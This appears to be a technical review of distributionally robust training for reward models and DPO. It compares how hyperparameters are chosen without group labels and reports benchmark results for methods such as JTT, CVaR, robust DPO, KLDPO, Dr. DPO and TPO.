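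### What happens without labelled validation data

Liu and colleagues tuned each of three methods twice, once for worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels and once for average accuracy. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
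| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

When tuned for average accuracy, all three had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. That comparison favours ERM, because Liu and colleagues had tuned ERM for the worst group. Zhai and colleagues made the comparison fairer in their DORO experiments on CelebA by selecting every model on average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 45.8% for ERM, 45.4% for CVaR with DORO and 20.7% for chi-square DRO. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) also reports that many methods that infer groups do worse than ERM on CelebA without labelled validation data.

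Researchers have continued to rely on group labels for tuning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that all the methods it compares use group labels to select the final model, including those designed to train without them. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that if a method is presented as needing no group information, selecting its model this way should count as oracle selection, which uses information that a real user would lack.

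Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, call an algorithm incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule depends on an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and they regard that assumption as part of the method. They compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, giving each algorithm 20 random settings per test, and found that carefully tuned ERM matched or beat the best published results. Those algorithms had environment labels, and without them some of the study's selection rules, such as holding out one environment at a time, are unavailable.

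### Why average accuracy leads to the wrong settings

A validation set drawn from the same pool as the training data contains the same shortcut, so a setting that makes the model rely less on the shortcut usually lowers average accuracy. In the length-and-accuracy example, JTT with λ = 1 is ordinary training and ranks 85% of pairs correctly. Any λ between 1.9 and 17 gives 75% on both groups, and so 75% overall. A developer who chose λ by average accuracy would pick 1 and get the original reward model.

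Other settings cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker penalties on large weights. On Waterbirds, the weight penalty they selected for JTT was 10,000 times as strong as the one for ERM. JTT also worked well only when the reference model trained for about 40 to 60 epochs, because shorter or longer training produced less informative error sets.

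Knowing the size of the smallest group worth protecting is not enough to set α for CVaR. On CelebA, the best α differed widely between two studies whose smallest groups were about the same size. Liu and colleagues got their best result with α at about 0.9%, the smallest group's share of the data. Zhai and colleagues, who used a smaller network and more groups, got theirs at 10% for CVaR and 20% for CVaR with DORO.

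Another approach is to make the method less sensitive to its settings. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) proposes BAM, a variant of JTT that adds a separate trainable offset to the first model's output for each example during training. The offsets can fit the hard examples while the network continues to get them wrong. BAM then removes the offsets, identifies the examples the network gets wrong, and continues training the same network with more weight on those examples.

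On Waterbirds, extending the first stage from 80 to 120 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy from 82.2% to 68.9% without offsets, but only from 88.8% to 88.5% with the strongest offsets tested. The upweighting factor still mattered, since values from 70 to 180 gave 88% to 90% but a value of 20 gave 80.1%. With preference pairs, the offsets would probably also fit wrong labels, and BAM would then upweight those pairs.

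### How many labelled examples are enough?

Liu and colleagues found that JTT can be tuned with few group-labelled validation examples. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the validation set (119 images) gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, about the same as the full set, but a twentieth gave only 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 images) gave 82.2%, compared with 81.1% for the full set.

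These results are probably optimistic for preference data. The Waterbirds validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and water, so 119 images include a dozen or so waterbirds on land. If the validation set had the same proportions as the training data, 119 images would include only one or two. Liu and colleagues also chose from a small set of candidates, with only three training lengths for the reference model on Waterbirds and two on the other datasets.

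Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested image models when both the training and validation data contained a very strong shortcut. So few validation examples contradicted the shortcut that tuning became unreliable even with group labels. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) found that when validation data are scarce, choosing settings by overall loss is often more reliable than by worst-group loss, because the worst-group estimate is so noisy.

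Suppose a neglected group makes up 1% of preference pairs. A random validation sample of 1,000 pairs would contain about ten from this group, and the standard error of the group's accuracy would be around 15 percentage points. Collecting 300 pairs from the group would reduce the standard error to about three points. For a known shortcut such as length, these pairs are easy to collect because a program can find them by counting words.

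### Choosing the model with the lowest worst-case loss

One way to tune a method that minimises a worst-case loss without group labels is to measure the same loss on validation data. Zhai and colleagues tried this with CVaR at α = 20%, and with a variant that first discards the 0.5% of examples with the highest losses. On CelebA, neither was a satisfactory substitute for group labels, and for three of the five training methods both worked less well than selecting models by average accuracy. They note that CVaR is only an upper bound on the worst group's loss, so the model with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest loss on that group.

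Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR can also favour one that has learned nothing. In the length-and-accuracy example, an untrained reward model that gives every answer the same score has a CVaR of 0.69 at α = 20%. This is lower than the CVaR for ordinary training (1.24), JTT with λ = 3 (1.13) and JTT with λ = 17/3 (1.39). Among those three, the criterion would choose λ = 3, which is reasonable in the accuracy story.

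*Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* restricts the worst case to reweightings that its adversary found during training. Its criterion, Minmax, saves the adversary from each checkpoint and discards adversaries whose reweightings differ too much from the original data. It then tests every checkpoint against all the remaining adversaries and keeps the one whose highest loss is lowest. In the experiment, 95% of the negative film reviews and 5% of the positive ones began with "so" in both the training and validation data. As a stopping criterion, Minmax recovered about 60% of the worst-group accuracy achieved with group labels, while average accuracy selected models that scored zero on the worst group.

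Results on real text were mixed. On one collection of tweets labelled for offensive language, the method's worst-group accuracy was 69.1% with Minmax and 63.1% with labelled selection. On another, it was 30.3% with Minmax and 47.6% with labelled selection.

### Comparing classes

*Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study that trained more than 10,000 models, found it surprisingly effective to stop training when accuracy on the worst class is highest. This criterion is simpler and requires only the ordinary labels. BAM uses a related criterion, the smallest average difference in accuracy between classes. When the BAM paper used this criterion to tune JTT, worst-group accuracy was 87.1% on Waterbirds and 75.4% on CelebA, compared with 86.8% and 78.7% when JTT was tuned with group labels.

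Worst-class accuracy and the difference in accuracy between classes don't help with tuning when the answers in each preference pair are randomly ordered, because a reward model's expected accuracy is then the same whether answer A or answer B won. Worst-class accuracy becomes a noisy version of average accuracy. The difference between classes is only noise, so a developer who minimised it would be choosing settings at random.

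### Inferring groups in the validation set

Developers can also infer groups in the validation data from a biased model's predictions. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) pretrains a network on unlabeled images and trains a linear classifier on its features. It then groups validation examples by their true label and the classifier's prediction. On one image dataset, accuracy averaged over these inferred groups correlated at 0.82 with accuracy averaged over the true groups in the test data. The correlation was 0.69 when an ordinary supervised network supplied the predictions.

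Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) introduce EVaLS in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. The method retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples. To tune it, they apply EIIL to the validation set, split each inferred environment by class and choose the settings with the highest worst-environment accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy this criterion and the earlier ones lose relative to selection with group labels.

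| Criterion | Test | Loss with this criterion | Loss with average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest CVaR | CVaR with DORO on CelebA | 32.3 | 26.8 |
| Minmax | Stopping point on film reviews | 19.7 | 51.0 |
| Smallest class difference | Stopping point, average of six datasets | 2.7 | 15.0 |
| Highest worst-class accuracy | Stopping point, average of six datasets | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Highest worst-environment accuracy | EVaLS, average of three image datasets | 0.6 | Not reported |

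Minmax closed 61% of the accuracy gap between selecting by average accuracy and selecting with group labels. Class difference closed 82% and worst-class accuracy closed 88%, while CVaR widened the gap. The tests differ too much to rank the criteria precisely. EVaLS also has fewer settings to choose than a method that retrains the whole network, which may help explain its small loss in accuracy.

Ghaznavi and colleagues limit EVaLS to datasets with spurious correlations, which in their classification excludes MultiNLI and CivilComments. On the datasets that qualify, the share of minority examples differed between the inferred environments by an average of 28.7 percentage points. The difference was less than two points for the class they examined on CivilComments and for two classes on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI result is discouraging for reward models because MultiNLI is the benchmark most like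 preference data in having balanced classes.

Inferred groups can still be better than an incomplete set of real labels. In another experiment, Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two shortcuts and provided group labels for only one. EVaLS did better on the worst group when they tuned it with inferred environments than with the labels for the known shortcut. A developer who tunes a reward model using group labels only for length could similarly miss its reliance on flattery.

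For preference pairs, the inferred groups would be the pairs on which a reference model agrees with the recorded label and the pairs on which it disagrees. Wrong labels can make this criterion select the worse model. In the earlier example with 100,000 pairs, a quarter of them mislabelled, a reward model that ranked every pair by true quality would match the recorded label on 98% of the first group but only 14% of the second. Random guessing would score 50% on both, so the criterion would rank it above the model that ranks by true quality.

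Real labels for the shortcut would give the same result, because the reference model's errors are exactly the pairs whose recorded label contradicts the shortcut. The problem is less severe for a common shortcut such as length. If a quarter of labels were wrong in data with the same proportions as Zhao and colleagues' data, the ideal reward model would score 61% on the pairs in which the shorter answer won. A validation set for worst-group accuracy still needs more carefully checked labels than one for average accuracy.

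### Reward-model benchmarks as validation sets

Public benchmarks are a convenient source of group labels. RewardBench 2, for example, is divided by type of task: factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and handling several equally good answers. Because these subsets don't separate examples by shortcut, a low score on one of them doesn't show whether length or tone is responsible.

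RM-Bench, published in 2024, is better suited to detecting a length shortcut. It covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Its hard comparisons pair a plainer correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one, as in the group on which a reward model that favours length does poorly. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalise length, and these would fail on comparisons where the correct answer is the more elaborate one. Developers should therefore check the lowest accuracy across all the style combinations, not just the hard ones.

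Choosing by a benchmark's average score has the same weakness as choosing by average validation accuracy. On the original RewardBench, for example, collaborative reward modelling has a higher average than an ordinary reward model but scores lower on the hard chat comparisons.

A good benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a good trained policy, meaning the language model that learns from the reward model. In the RewardBench 2 experiments, scores correlated strongly with performance when the reward model picked the best of several sampled answers. They predicted performance less well in reinforcement learning, where a high-scoring reward model could still produce a worse policy if the two were built on different base models. A benchmark can therefore help rule out poor settings, but to choose among the best ones, a developer also needs to train policies and compare their answers on the groups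 of interest.

### Why the tuning benchmark can't also be the test

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose 20 settings all produce reward models with a true accuracy of 70% on a subset of 200 pairs. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 76% on average. With 2,000 pairs, it would score about 72%. Reward models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect is probably smaller.

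*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes a way to measure how much tuning on the test set inflates the result. Developers run the selection procedure twice, once with validation data and once with test data, keeping everything else the same. The inflation is the difference in test accuracy between the two runs.

More pairs would reduce the noise but wouldn't show how the reward model treats groups missing from the benchmark. If a developer chooses λ by accuracy on RM-Bench's concise answers, a high score shows that the tuning worked for length but is little evidence about how the model handles flattery. Holding out whole subsets is a better test of robustness to unnamed groups. For example, the developer could tune on length and formatting, then report accuracy on flattery and factual errors without further tuning.

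Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers disclose any use of test data for model selection and limit how often they use it. When they selected models with test data, they allowed 20 evaluations per algorithm and evaluated only the final checkpoint of each training run.

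## What happened when reward models were trained for the worst case?

Researchers appear to have tested only one of the three families, adversarial reweighting, directly on reward models. Mandal and colleagues trained reward models to minimise their loss under the worst reweighting of the data. Their best setting raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 72.3% to 72.9%, which is within the variation between runs, and lowered accuracy on the category where ordinary training did worst. Robust versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, brought larger gains, but few of those experiments measured accuracy on a neglected group.

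### The objective and the algorithm

The method solves

minimise over r: max over D with d(D, D₀) ≤ ρ: average over D of −log σ(Δ),

where D₀ is the distribution of the training pairs and D is any reweighting of it within distance ρ. Mandal and colleagues mainly use total-variation distance, which is the share of the total weight that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With ρ = 0 the method is ordinary training, and with ρ = 1 the adversary can put all the weight on a single pair.

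The algorithm applies this objective to one batch at a time:

1. Draw a random batch of n pairs and compute the current reward model's loss on each.
2. Starting from equal weights of 1/n, find the weights within distance ρ that make the weighted loss as high as possible.
3. Update the reward model with the weighted gradient, then draw a new batch.

This needs no group labels and no second model. As in CVaR training, the weights change at every step.

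Mandal and colleagues prove that the procedure gets close to the lowest possible worst-case loss if both the learned reward and the raters' true reward are linear, meaning weighted sums of fixed features. Getting within ε of this minimum takes on the order of 1/ε² updates, and the batch size has to grow slightly faster than 1/ε², so halving ε takes at least 16 times as many pairs. Batch size matters because the worst reweighting of a small batch differs from the worst reweighting of the whole dataset, and the bound on this difference shrinks only in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the batch size.

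Because neural reward models are not linear, the argument shows only that their training approaches a point where small changes no longer lower the worst-case loss. Even the theorem for linear models concerns worst-case loss rather than accuracy.

### Where the extra weight goes

In a batch of ten pairs, each pair starts with a weight of 0.1. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary can move 0.2 of the total weight. It raises the loss most by moving that 0.2 from the two pairs with the lowest losses to the pair with the highest loss. The two lowest-loss pairs then have a weight of 0, the highest-loss pair has 0.3, and the other seven stay at 0.1.

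CVaR caps each pair's weight, so it has to spread the extra weight over several pairs. A total-variation limit has no such cap, so all the extra weight can go to the pair with the highest loss. In a batch of n pairs, that pair counts 1 + ρn times as much as in ordinary training. At ρ = 0.2, the factor is 3 in a batch of 10, 4.2 in a batch of 16 and 26.6 in a batch of 128. Mandal and colleagues used a machine with eight processors and 16 pairs per processor, so the factor was 4.2 if each processor weighted its own pairs separately and 26.6 if all 128 pairs were weighted together.

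Concentrating the weight on one pair makes the updates noisy. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights gives a standard estimate of how many equally weighted pairs a batch is worth. Since one pair always has a weight above ρ, a batch of any size is worth fewer than 1/ρ² pairs. This limit is 25 pairs at ρ = 0.2, about six at 0.4 and fewer than two at 0.8.

The pair with the highest loss may have a wrong label. If a random quarter of labels are wrong, 99% of batches of 16 pairs contain at least one mislabeled pair. A reward model that has learned to rank answers well will usually have its highest loss in such a batch on a mislabeled pair.

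A small radius protects only large groups. Reweighting the pooled data to match a group with share α requires moving 1 − α of the weight, so a guarantee for every group that makes up at least 20% of the data requires a radius of ρ = 0.8. With ρ = 0.2, a group's share can rise by at most 20 percentage points. In the length-and-accuracy example, the pairs in which the longer answer lost could then rise from 15% of the data to 35%. At this radius, the reward model with the lowest worst-case loss uses length alone, with a coefficient of 0.62. At ρ = 0.35 and above, the model with the lowest worst-case loss gives every answer the same score.

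### Results for the reward models

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which pools several public preference datasets. They trained for two epochs, using settings from earlier work. The table shows mean accuracy on RewardBench over five runs.

| Training | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
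| Ordinary | 96.5% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 66.8% | 72.3% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 96.6% | 44.3% | 80.8% | 68.9% | 72.7% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 97.1% | 42.5% | 80.9% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| ρ = 0.4 | 87.2% | 33.5% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| ρ = 0.6 | 82.3% | 33.6% | 58.2% | 50.5% | 56.2% |
| ρ = 0.8 | 75.4% | 37.3% | 56.5% | 47.4% | 54.1% |
| ρ = 1.0 | 60.6% | 32.3% | 48.2% | 44.7% | 46.4% |

At ρ = 0.2, the average rose by 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 based on the errors reported for each row. Reasoning rose by 4.6 points (standard error 2.4), and Chat-Hard fell by 2.5 points (standard error 0.7). The loss on Chat-Hard is therefore the best supported of the three changes. The gains are also slightly overstated, because Mandal and colleagues identified 0.2 as the best radius from these same benchmark scores.

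Guaranteeing protection for groups that make up 20% of the data requires a radius of 0.8, and average accuracy at that radius was 54.1%. At a radius small enough for the model to train well, the guarantee covers only groups that make up at least 80% of the data and modest changes in the shares of smaller groups.

A second table in the paper breaks down a single run by subset, and its averages differ greatly from the five-run means. At ρ = 0.4, the single run averaged 74.6%, the highest of any setting, while the five-run mean was 61.0%. At ρ = 1, the figures were 73.4% and 46.4%. If the single run was one of the five, the other four averaged about 58% and 40% at these settings. Training with a large radius therefore seems to work in some runs and fail badly in others. This suggests that noisy updates caused much of the collapse, since an objective that always favoured equal scores should have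 harmed every run.

In the single run at ρ = 0.2, the gain in reasoning came mainly from the mathematics subset, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 61.7%. Average accuracy over six programming languages rose by only about one point. Mandal and colleagues highlight larger gains, including 23.4 points in mathematics, but those figures use the best radius for each subset separately.

The gain in mathematics also depended on the training data. When Mandal and colleagues removed Anthropic's dialogue data, ordinary training scored about 57% on the mathematics subset in each of two runs, and robust training at ρ = 0.2 scored 55.9%. The two ordinary runs averaged 73.6% and 73.0% overall, a difference as large as the one between the robust and ordinary models in the main experiment. When they removed the Chatbot Arena data instead, the overall average was 72.5% with ordinary training and 72.4% with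 robust training at ρ = 0.2.

A chi-square limit looked somewhat better, raising the average from 73.0% to 74.5% at a radius of 0.2, but at a radius of 0.4 the average fell to 56.5%. These results also come from single runs.

### Worst-case robustness or a small average gain?

Chat-Hard is the most informative category for this question because four of its six subsets are adversarial, with worse answers that look better on the surface. In the single run, the ordinary Gemma reward model ranked 22% to 47% of these pairs correctly, depending on the subset. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model was evidently relying on features that favored the worse answer. These pairs therefore resemble the ones that contradict a shortcut in the training data.

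Robust training did not help on the four adversarial subsets. At ρ = 0.2, accuracy stayed the same on two of them and fell by 0.8 and 6.4 points on the other two. In the appendix, Mandal and colleagues report that with a larger model, Mistral 7B, accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points on all four.

The Mistral results otherwise follow the same pattern as the Gemma results. At ρ = 0.2, Reasoning rose from 71.5% to 74.6% and Chat-Hard fell from 61.4% to 56.1%. The average fell slightly, from 79.3% to 78.8%, and was 69.1% at ρ = 0.4.

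The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to the benchmark's categories, because they are not groups within the training data. But the method was meant to do well on data that differ from the training set, and results got worse on the hardest such data in the benchmark. The experiment is therefore evidence of a possible gain in mathematics rather than of worst-case robustness. Mandal and colleagues write that it isn't clear in advance why DRO should help with reasoning.

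The researchers could have run a better test on Unified-Feedback by measuring accuracy on held-out pairs from each source, which would have shown whether robust training helped the source with the lowest accuracy. They knew which pairs came from at least some of the sources, because they ran experiments that left one source out.

### Training the policy for the worst case

Mandal and colleagues also applied robust training to the next stage of RLHF, policy optimisation. Their theory covers a reweighted form of natural policy gradient, but in the experiments they reweighted proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm commonly used in RLHF. They trained the policies on 5,000 examples, using the same radius for each policy as for its reward model. In separate experiments, they applied total-variation reweighting to DPO, training on the same 400,000 pairs they had used for the reward models.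 The table compares ordinary training with robust training at one of the better radii for each method. Unified-Feedback is the training distribution, and the other two columns show results on new datasets.

| Base model | Training | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | PPO, ordinary | 59.8% | 66.9% | 59.9% |
| Gemma 2B | PPO, ρ = 0.1 | 59.8% | 68.1% | 61.6% |
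| Gemma 2B | DPO, ordinary | 60.9% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2B | DPO, ρ = 0.8 | 64.4% | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| Mistral 7B | PPO, ordinary | 36.8% | 42.1% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | PPO, ρ = 0.1 | 48.4% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO, ordinary | 69.5% | 75.5% | 67.7% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO, ρ = 0.8 | 72.1% | 79.6% | 73.1% |

The gains for PPO on Gemma were small, and they disappeared at ρ = 0.2, the best radius for the reward models, where all three scores were slightly lower than with ordinary PPO. The Mistral gains look large only because ordinary PPO did so badly. If these scores are shares of pairs ranked correctly, ordinary PPO did worse than guessing on all three datasets, which suggests that the baseline run had failed.

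On RewardBench, one PPO run on Gemma improved from 48.7% to 52.3% at ρ = 0.1, with most of the gain in reasoning. This test counts a pair as correct if the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Each added word usually lowers the probability of the whole answer, so policies tend to score higher on pairs where the chosen answer is shorter.

Robust DPO was the paper's most consistent success. It improved on ordinary DPO with both base models and tolerated radii at which the reward models collapsed. However, it also raised accuracy on the training distribution, by 3.5 points for Gemma and 2.6 for Mistral, whereas protection against a shift normally lowers accuracy somewhat when no shift occurs. A plausible explanation is that ordinary DPO had not finished learning after the single epoch of training, and that giving more weight to high-loss pairs sped up learning.

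### Other robust versions of DPO

Any reweighting method for reward models can also be used with DPO, because DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss. But the choice of distance determines both the kind and the size of shifts a method protects against (*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, propose two versions. Both aim to protect against changes in the overall distribution of preferences, such as a move to users in another region, and neither needs group labels. KLDPO limits the reweighting by KL divergence and gives pair i a weight proportional to

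exp((ℓᵢ − mean loss)/τ).

A smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. WDPO uses Wasserstein distance, which lets the adversary slightly change the pairs themselves instead of only reweighting them. In practice, WDPO adds a penalty that is large when small changes to the input would change the loss a lot.

For simple linear policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for both robust methods, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, where n is the amount of data. If these rates are exact, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with the robust methods and four times as much with ordinary DPO. They don't know whether a better analysis would close the gap.

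Their first experiment used GPT-2 and preferences generated from a mixture of two rewards, one for text expressing fear and one for anger. The training mixture strongly favoured fear, and the test mixtures gradually shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture but got worse as the mixture changed, while both robust versions stayed stable. In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on pairs of quality ratings, and both robust versions did better than DPO on all five ratings in the test. Neither experiment contained a hidden group of raters, because in each a single reward function generated all the training labels. The robust models may have done better after the shift because they had specialised less in the training reward.

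The largest experiment used LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues generated ten answers and paired the ones that an existing reward model scored highest and lowest. On tests of general abilities, KLDPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 62% to 72–75% and its mathematics score from 3% to 22–24%. Its multistep reasoning score fell from 44% to 34–36%.

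These gains depend heavily on the baseline. In *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026), ordinary DPO on the same 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.4% for instructions and 19.5% for mathematics, close to what KLDPO achieved. The two experiments used different training data, and DPO's 3% score for mathematics in the KLDPO experiment suggests that it had damaged the model there. KLDPO may have prevented that damage, which is useful but different from serving a neglected group better.

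The published formula also makes KLDPO's weights very unequal. The larger models used τ of 0.005 or 0.01. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 500 million times the weight. Even small differences in loss within a batch would therefore put nearly all the weight on a single pair, much as a total-variation radius of 1 does.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced Dr. DPO, which does the reverse. It gives less weight to pairs with high losses, to protect against flipped labels. A pair with loss ℓ gets a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/β′), so a smaller β′ makes the weights more unequal. For two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58 at the default β′ = 1, and about 2 and 0 at β′ = 0.1. The formula picks the reweighting with the highest likelihood, which is the most favourable one, although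 Wu and colleagues describe this as optimising for the worst case.

At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO weights each preference pair in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. Apart from rescaling within the batch, generalised cross-entropy, the loss that Learning from Failure uses to bias its first model, applies the same factor at q = 1. If wrong labels are rare and the reward model already relies on length, Dr. DPO could therefore strengthen that reliance, which it was not designed to correct.

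Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model called Pythia on Anthropic's dialogue data, without group labels.

| Measure | Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 0% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 40% | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| Wins against the chosen answers | 0% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Wins against the chosen answers | 40% | 49.0% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO did better in every comparison, and on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model it raised the win rate from 59.1% to 63.7%. But its win rate was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with none. Robustness can't easily explain that, which suggests that the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, is noisy. None of these results shows accuracy by group.

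### TPO and worst-group accuracy

TPO, published in October 2026, is the only one of these DPO methods whose experiments report worst-group accuracy. It protects against simultaneous changes in the groups' proportions, the prompts within a group, and the preferences. It needs groups, which Jian and Yang create by clustering the prompts and answers when no labels are available.

Each part of TPO adds something to ordinary DPO. For group proportions, it gives more weight to groups with a high loss, up to a limit. For prompts, it shifts the network's numerical representation of each prompt slightly in the direction that increases the loss. For preferences, it assumes that up to a share s of labels could be reversed, which changes the loss on a pair to

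−log σ(Δ) + s · max(Δ, 0).

For s between 0 and 0.5, this loss is smallest at a margin of log((1 − s)/s). That margin is 4.6 at s = 0.01 and 1.4 at s = 0.2, so training does not keep pushing the scores further apart.

Jian and Yang tested TPO on short texts expressing emotions, divided into six clusters that each made up between 3% and 40% of the training data. In the hardest test, every cluster was equally common, synonyms replaced some words in the prompts, and the reward changed from mostly fear to mostly anger. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-cluster accuracy, both as means over three runs.

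| Method | Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | LLaMA, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.60% / 76.40% | 87.44% / 82.61% |
| Dr. DPO | 81.27% / 75.22% | 85.51% / 79.13% |
| WDPO | 84.21% / 78.76% | 86.71% / 81.16% |
| TPO, group weights only | 82.06% / 76.11% | 87.54% / 82.90% |
| TPO, all three parts | 85.25% / 79.94% | 88.31% / 83.19% |

Full TPO did best on both models, although it beat DPO by only 0.6 points on the worst LLaMA cluster. Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both models. WDPO did worse than DPO on one of them, even though Xu and colleagues found WDPO consistently better in a similar test.

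Group weights alone made little difference, even when only the clusters' proportions changed. In that test, worst-cluster accuracy for Qwen was 76.8% with group weights and 76.2% with DPO, and for LLaMA it was 83.4% with both. Shifting the prompts' representations alone raised Qwen's worst-cluster accuracy to 80.4%, so most of TPO's gain on Qwen seems to come from smoother predictions rather than from protecting neglected clusters. The clusters may not have been neglected in the first place, because texts about similar things don't necessarily share a shortcut.

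Jian and Yang tuned TPO by average validation accuracy, which is a strength of the experiment because a developer without group labels can also measure it. They compared preference accuracy on models with up to 3 billion parameters and tested general abilities on a model with 8 billion. On the larger model, TPO raised the score for following instructions from 75.4% to as much as 79.6% and changed most other scores by about a point or less. They also compared the robust methods on the 1-billion-parameter model, where average scores for general abilities were 28.3% for DPO, 28.0% for WDPO, 29.0% for Dr. DPO and 28.8% for TPO.

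| Method | What it protects against | Effect on high-loss pairs | Group labels | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO (Mandal and colleagues) | Changes in the mix of prompts | More weight | Not needed | 7 billion parameters |
| KLDPO | Changes in overall preferences | More weight | Not needed | 8 billion |
| WDPO | Changes in overall preferences | No reweighting | Not needed | 3 billion |
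| Dr. DPO | Flipped labels | Less weight | Not needed | 13 billion |
| TPO | Changes in groups, prompts and preferences | More weight for high-loss groups | Needed, or replaced by clusters | 8 billion |

### Have EIIL, JTT or ARL been tested on reward models?

Brief literature searches, including one on robotics, found no direct test of EIIL, JTT or ARL on a reward model, though one may exist.

The work most similar to ARL is a DPO method in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026). It uses a small network to set each pair's weight from the difference and the sum of the two answers' scores. However, it is designed to reduce the influence of wrong labels, not to find neglected groups.

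Even papers on robust reward models don't necessarily compare their methods with these families. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses two baselines in its main comparison, an ordinary reward model and an earlier robust one called RRM. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) reweights preference pairs, but it uses target datasets to decide which pairs matter.

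The problem is well documented in robotics. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) shows that rewards learned from preferences pick up spurious features and lead to undesirable behaviour on three benchmark tasks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of its baselines after a shift, but its method requires written reasons for each preference.

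A direct test of EIIL would need a way to choose the reference reward model. Creager and colleagues suggest picking one that does much worse on validation data with the kind of shift the developer expects than on the training data. For length, that would mean a reward model that is much less accurate on pairs in which the shorter answer is better than on the pooled pairs. A fair comparison would also include JTT with the same reference model, since both methods start from that model's errors.

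### What each family costs

EIIL and JTT both require a reference model, which added less than 1% to EIIL's training time on Waterbirds. The increase is proportionally larger for reward models. When the final model trains for only one or two epochs, a one-epoch reference model adds 50% to 100% to the training time.

Mandal and colleagues' Gemma reward models took about six hours to train for two epochs on eight H100 processors. The estimates below start from that figure and assume that a reference model trains for one epoch, scoring every pair once takes an hour, and the error set contains 15% of the pairs.

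| Method | Extra work | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 6 hours |
| CVaR or total-variation DRO | Sorting each batch by loss | About 6 hours |
| ARL with a small second network | One extra small update per batch | About 6 hours |
| ARL with a second network as large as the reward model | A second model of the same size | About 12 hours |
| EIIL | Reference model, scoring and assignment | About 10 hours |
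| JTT, multiplying the loss on errors | Reference model and scoring | About 10 hours |
| JTT, copying each error 17/3 times on average | The same, plus 70% more training data | About 14 hours |

Whether DRO adds little computation depends on the batch size. The adversary can only give weight to pairs that are in the batch. If a neglected group makes up 1% of the pairs, only 15% of batches of 16 contain a pair from it, compared with 72% of batches of 128. When a large batch doesn't fit in memory, a developer can compute all the losses first and then process the weighted pairs in smaller pieces, but this adds roughly a third to the computation.

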